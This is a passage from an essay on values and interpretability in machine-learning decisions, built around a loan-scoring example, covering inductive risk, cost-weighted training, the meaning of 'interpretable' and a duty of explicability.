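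Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is safe for a child, and a vet wants to know whether it is safe for a pet monkey. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly, and always applying the stricter standard would be wrong for the monkey. The scientist should instead state a probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh the consequences.

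Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.62 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.62, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

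Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive to the lender. The developer reports a probability of 0.62, the managers set the threshold, and a charity that cares more about wrongful refusals can use the same predictor with a threshold of 0.58. But the division works only if the developer reports a probability. Many scoring tools report bands such as "high risk", as COMPAS did for Loomis, and someone had to decide where on its ten-point scale "high" begins. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but offers a new defence of his conclusion, based partly on the form in which scientists must report their results.

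A more serious problem is that value judgements can affect the probability itself. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) shows this with a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats different doses for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Experts examined the same slides again in 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who examined them in 1990, at the paper industry's request, could not agree and settled cases by majority vote.

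A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. One who calls them all cancerous will impose unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because an expert would recognise other damage in the livers of rats on the higher doses. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which error would be worse. A regulator who sees only the final tumour rates cannot make that judgement for them. She limits the role of values to deciding how much uncertainty to tolerate, since hoping that dioxin is harmless is no evidence that it is.

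The lender's developers face a similar choice when they label old loans. Suppose that among past borrowers like our applicant, 62 in 100 repaid on time, 10 repaid in full but several months late, and 28 never did. If the developers count late payers as defaulters, she scores 0.62 and the lender refuses her. If they count them as having repaid, she scores 0.72, which is above the threshold. Jeffrey could reasonably answer that the developers should report all three figures and let the managers decide what a late payment costs. That would work here, but developers make hundreds of such choices and cannot refer them all to the managers.

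### Costs hidden in training

Developers can also train a predictor to treat some errors as worse than others. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that the data never determine a single correct model, and that developers of yes-or-no classifiers have to make social value judgements when they decide how much weight each kind of error gets in training. The Prindle Institute (2021) explains that, of the two options Karaca describes, cost-insensitive training treats all errors as equally bad, while cost-sensitive training gives them different weights, which the developer chooses.

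Suppose the developer gives each defaulter in the training data a weight of seven and each borrower who repaid a weight of three. Among a hundred people like our applicant, the 62 who repaid carry 186 of the total weight of 452, so a model that fits the weighted data well gives her a score of about 0.41. The lender refuses everyone below 0.50, which looks like a neutral cutoff. If the developer had given those who repaid a weight of five, to include the 2,000 euros of harm, she would have scored about 0.54 and got the loan. SHAP could divide either score between her income and her debts without showing that the choice of weights determined whether she got the loan.

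When the predictor can output a probability, a fairly simple remedy is to train it to estimate plain probabilities and to account for how serious each kind of error is only when setting the threshold. Managers, regulators and applicants can then find how the errors are weighed. Otherwise, an explanation has to cover how the developer built the predictor. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, notes that most explanation tools deal with the facts in a person's file, and argues that explanations should also include design choices, such as the formula used to penalise errors in training.

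Costs also affect which predictor is best. Suppose one predictor makes 40 mistakes per thousand applicants (10 defaults and 30 wrongful refusals), and another makes 30 (20 defaults and 10 wrongful refusals). The first costs the lender 160,000 euros and the second 170,000, so a lender that cares only about profit will choose the first, although it is less accurate. If the lender counts another 2,000 euros for each wrongful refusal, the totals become 220,000 and 190,000, and the second is better. Haimerl and Reich, in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, likewise want evaluations of medical predictors to include the costs of their errors.

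Not every technical choice is a moral one. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks that some who argue otherwise infer this too quickly from the fact that data never settle which model is right. A developer may have an evidential reason to prefer one method, namely good theoretical grounds to expect it to predict new cases well. Sterkenburg still accepts that value judgements inevitably enter when developers put such methods into practice. The useful question for the lender is which technical choices would change if it cared more about the people it refuses.

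Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater inductive risk calls for both stricter empirical testing and more transparency. On that view, we must consider the consequences of a predictor's mistakes before deciding how opaque it may be.

### What "interpretable" is supposed to mean

Suppose the lender's board decides that its next predictor must be interpretable. One supplier offers a ten-line scorecard, another a neural network with SHAP values, and a third a network with a program that writes counterfactual letters. All three can claim to meet the condition. Zachary Lipton complained in 2018 that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and that few papers define it or explain why it matters. Beisbart and Räz report that Lipton found at least five purposes for which people want it: to increase trust in a model, to learn about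 causes, to check whether the model will work elsewhere, to get more information about a decision, and to make decisions fair. The counterfactual letters might help an applicant understand the lender's decision, but the board would learn little from them about whether the predictor will work in another region.

Beisbart and Räz see four tasks here for philosophers: clarifying what interpretability means, explaining why it is valuable, providing frameworks that relate its different kinds, and working out what people can reasonably expect of it. The board has skipped the first two. If it had asked for a predictor whose refusals a loan officer can check against the file, the suppliers would have had a definite requirement to meet.

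Krishnan would go further and pursue the aims behind interpretability without mentioning the concept. Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, like money. People want money mostly for what it buys, but giving it up and bartering for each thing would be foolish. The comparison is fair for a scorecard, which serves many purposes at once, but less so for SHAP values, which serve few.

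Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests stating separately what someone wants explained and what explains it. A model's inner workings or training could be part of the explanation even if, as people often say, applicants have no interest in the inner workings themselves. Our applicant wants to know about her score, and if the developer weighted defaulters seven to three, that weighting is one of the reasons for her score.

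Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, makes three complaints about tools like LIME and SHAP. It is unclear what their explanations should be faithful to, they rarely come with error rates, and researchers treat an explanation as a finished product when it should be a process of question and answer.

The first complaint concerns a long dispute over how to measure a predictor's reliance on a given fact. Some methods shuffle that fact among the files and measure how much worse the predictions get. If the files record both sex and pregnancy, this creates pregnant men, and critics say that the results are misleading. Defenders say that shuffling shows what the predictor uses. Watson argues that the two sides are answering different questions, so a lender can choose a method by deciding which question it is asking. A lender that suspects its predictor of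 discriminating wants to know what the predictor uses, and can legitimately use impossible applicants to find out. A lender that wants to know why people default needs a method that preserves how the facts go together in real life.

The complaint about error rates also has practical consequences. Watson borrows the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed a mistake. LIME's simple model can give the same fact a positive, negative or zero weight depending on the size of the neighbourhood it covers, but the user usually sees one number with no warning. The lender could run LIME a hundred times, varying the random copies of our applicant's file and the size of the neighbourhood. If her debts ranked first in only 55 of the runs, the lender should not tell her that they were the main reason.

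She would also benefit from being able to ask a follow-up question. If she were told that her debts were too high, she might want to know whether her student loan counted as much as a credit card debt would have, and she could not learn that from a single chart.

### The principle of explicability

Vague terms cause more trouble in codes of ethics, because organisations are supposed to follow those codes. Floridi and his colleagues found that codes for AI share four principles with medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. They proposed a fifth, explicability. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, explains that explicability combines the question of how a system works with the question of who is responsible for the way it works. An account of the network might answer the first question, but our applicant would need an answer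 to the second to find the managers who chose 0.70.

Cheon argues that explicability is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier reason overrides it. Developers, the organisations that use their systems, and regulators have this duty when a predictor assesses people in ways that affect their lives. A hospital might justifiably put accuracy first when a wrong diagnosis could kill. An emergency service might have no time for explanations, and a detailed explanation of a hiring decision could reveal private information.

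Cheon argues that explanations are owed to two groups for different reasons. Decision-makers need them to keep control of their decisions, and the people decided about need them so that their trust is warranted. Robbins had argued that explanations should go only to decision-makers, since a refused loan applicant may not know enough about lending to judge whether her debt-to-income ratio was a good reason to refuse her. Cheon replies that explanations serve trust as well as control, and that an explanation can be necessary for judging a decision without being sufficient. This seems right, and an applicant who lacks the expertise can take the explanation to an adviser who has it.

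Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Cheon holds that people cannot tell whether an opaque predictor's decisions are acceptable, but a regulator can detect some kinds of unfairness by comparing refusals across groups. The pairing of purposes with people also leaves out the applicant's autonomy. Her wish to plan her next application is separate from whether she can trust the lender.

Even a prima facie duty to explain means that the lender needs a reason for not explaining. The lender can cite its network's greater accuracy only if it has built a good interpretable model and compared the two. Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. That condition is hard to apply to someone who needs a loan and will sign whatever the lender offers.

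### Objections to relying on philosophers

Philosophers disagree about most of this. Räz observes that they have found no generally accepted theory of scientific explanation since Carl Hempel's work in 1948, and they still dispute Rudner's argument after seventy years. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to take a finished definition of explanation from philosophy and build it into software. It matters less where the rival views have the same practical consequence. Rudner and Jeffrey disagreed about whether scientists should weigh the harm errors could cause, but on either view somebody has to weigh it before the lender refuses anyone. Philosophy can show that a figure for the harm of wrongful refusal is missing, but it can't supply the figure. For that, the lender would do better to ask an economist what refused applicants pay elsewhere.

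Psychology and law may also be better guides for designers. According to Beisbart and Räz, the computer scientist Tim Miller wanted research on explanation to stop relying on computer scientists' own intuitions about what a good explanation is, so he turned to the social sciences as well as philosophy. Only experiments can show whether loan officers make fewer mistakes with an explanation, and the law determines what the lender must put in its letter. On both matters, designers should listen to psychologists and lawyers first.

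Conceptual work is still necessary alongside these fields. Kasirzadeh points out that Miller's survey concentrates on everyday causal explanations of particular events, which leaves out design choices like the weights used in training. Räz disputes the suggestion, which he attributes to Miller, that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?" If a predictor is a simple weighted sum, the lender can explain a score completely by showing the sum. Experiments cannot decide what an explanation is for. People in the fact-checking experiment found the explanations helpful, but their choices did not improve. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the explanations were meant to please them or to help them judge.

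The remaining worry is that arguing about concepts delays testing. Researchers did not have to agree on a definition of opacity to discover that systems for detecting COVID-19 relied on shortcuts, and a lender that waited for a definition would go on refusing people in the meantime. The objection is right about any distinction that would not change what someone measures. Whether a car can betray its driver, for example, makes no difference to any test the lender could run on its predictor, so the lender can start testing before philosophers settle the question. Other distinctions do affect measurement. The participants who rated skin-lesion predictions gave nearly the same answers about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so researchers who want to study trust have to decide what they mean by it before they write the questionnaire.
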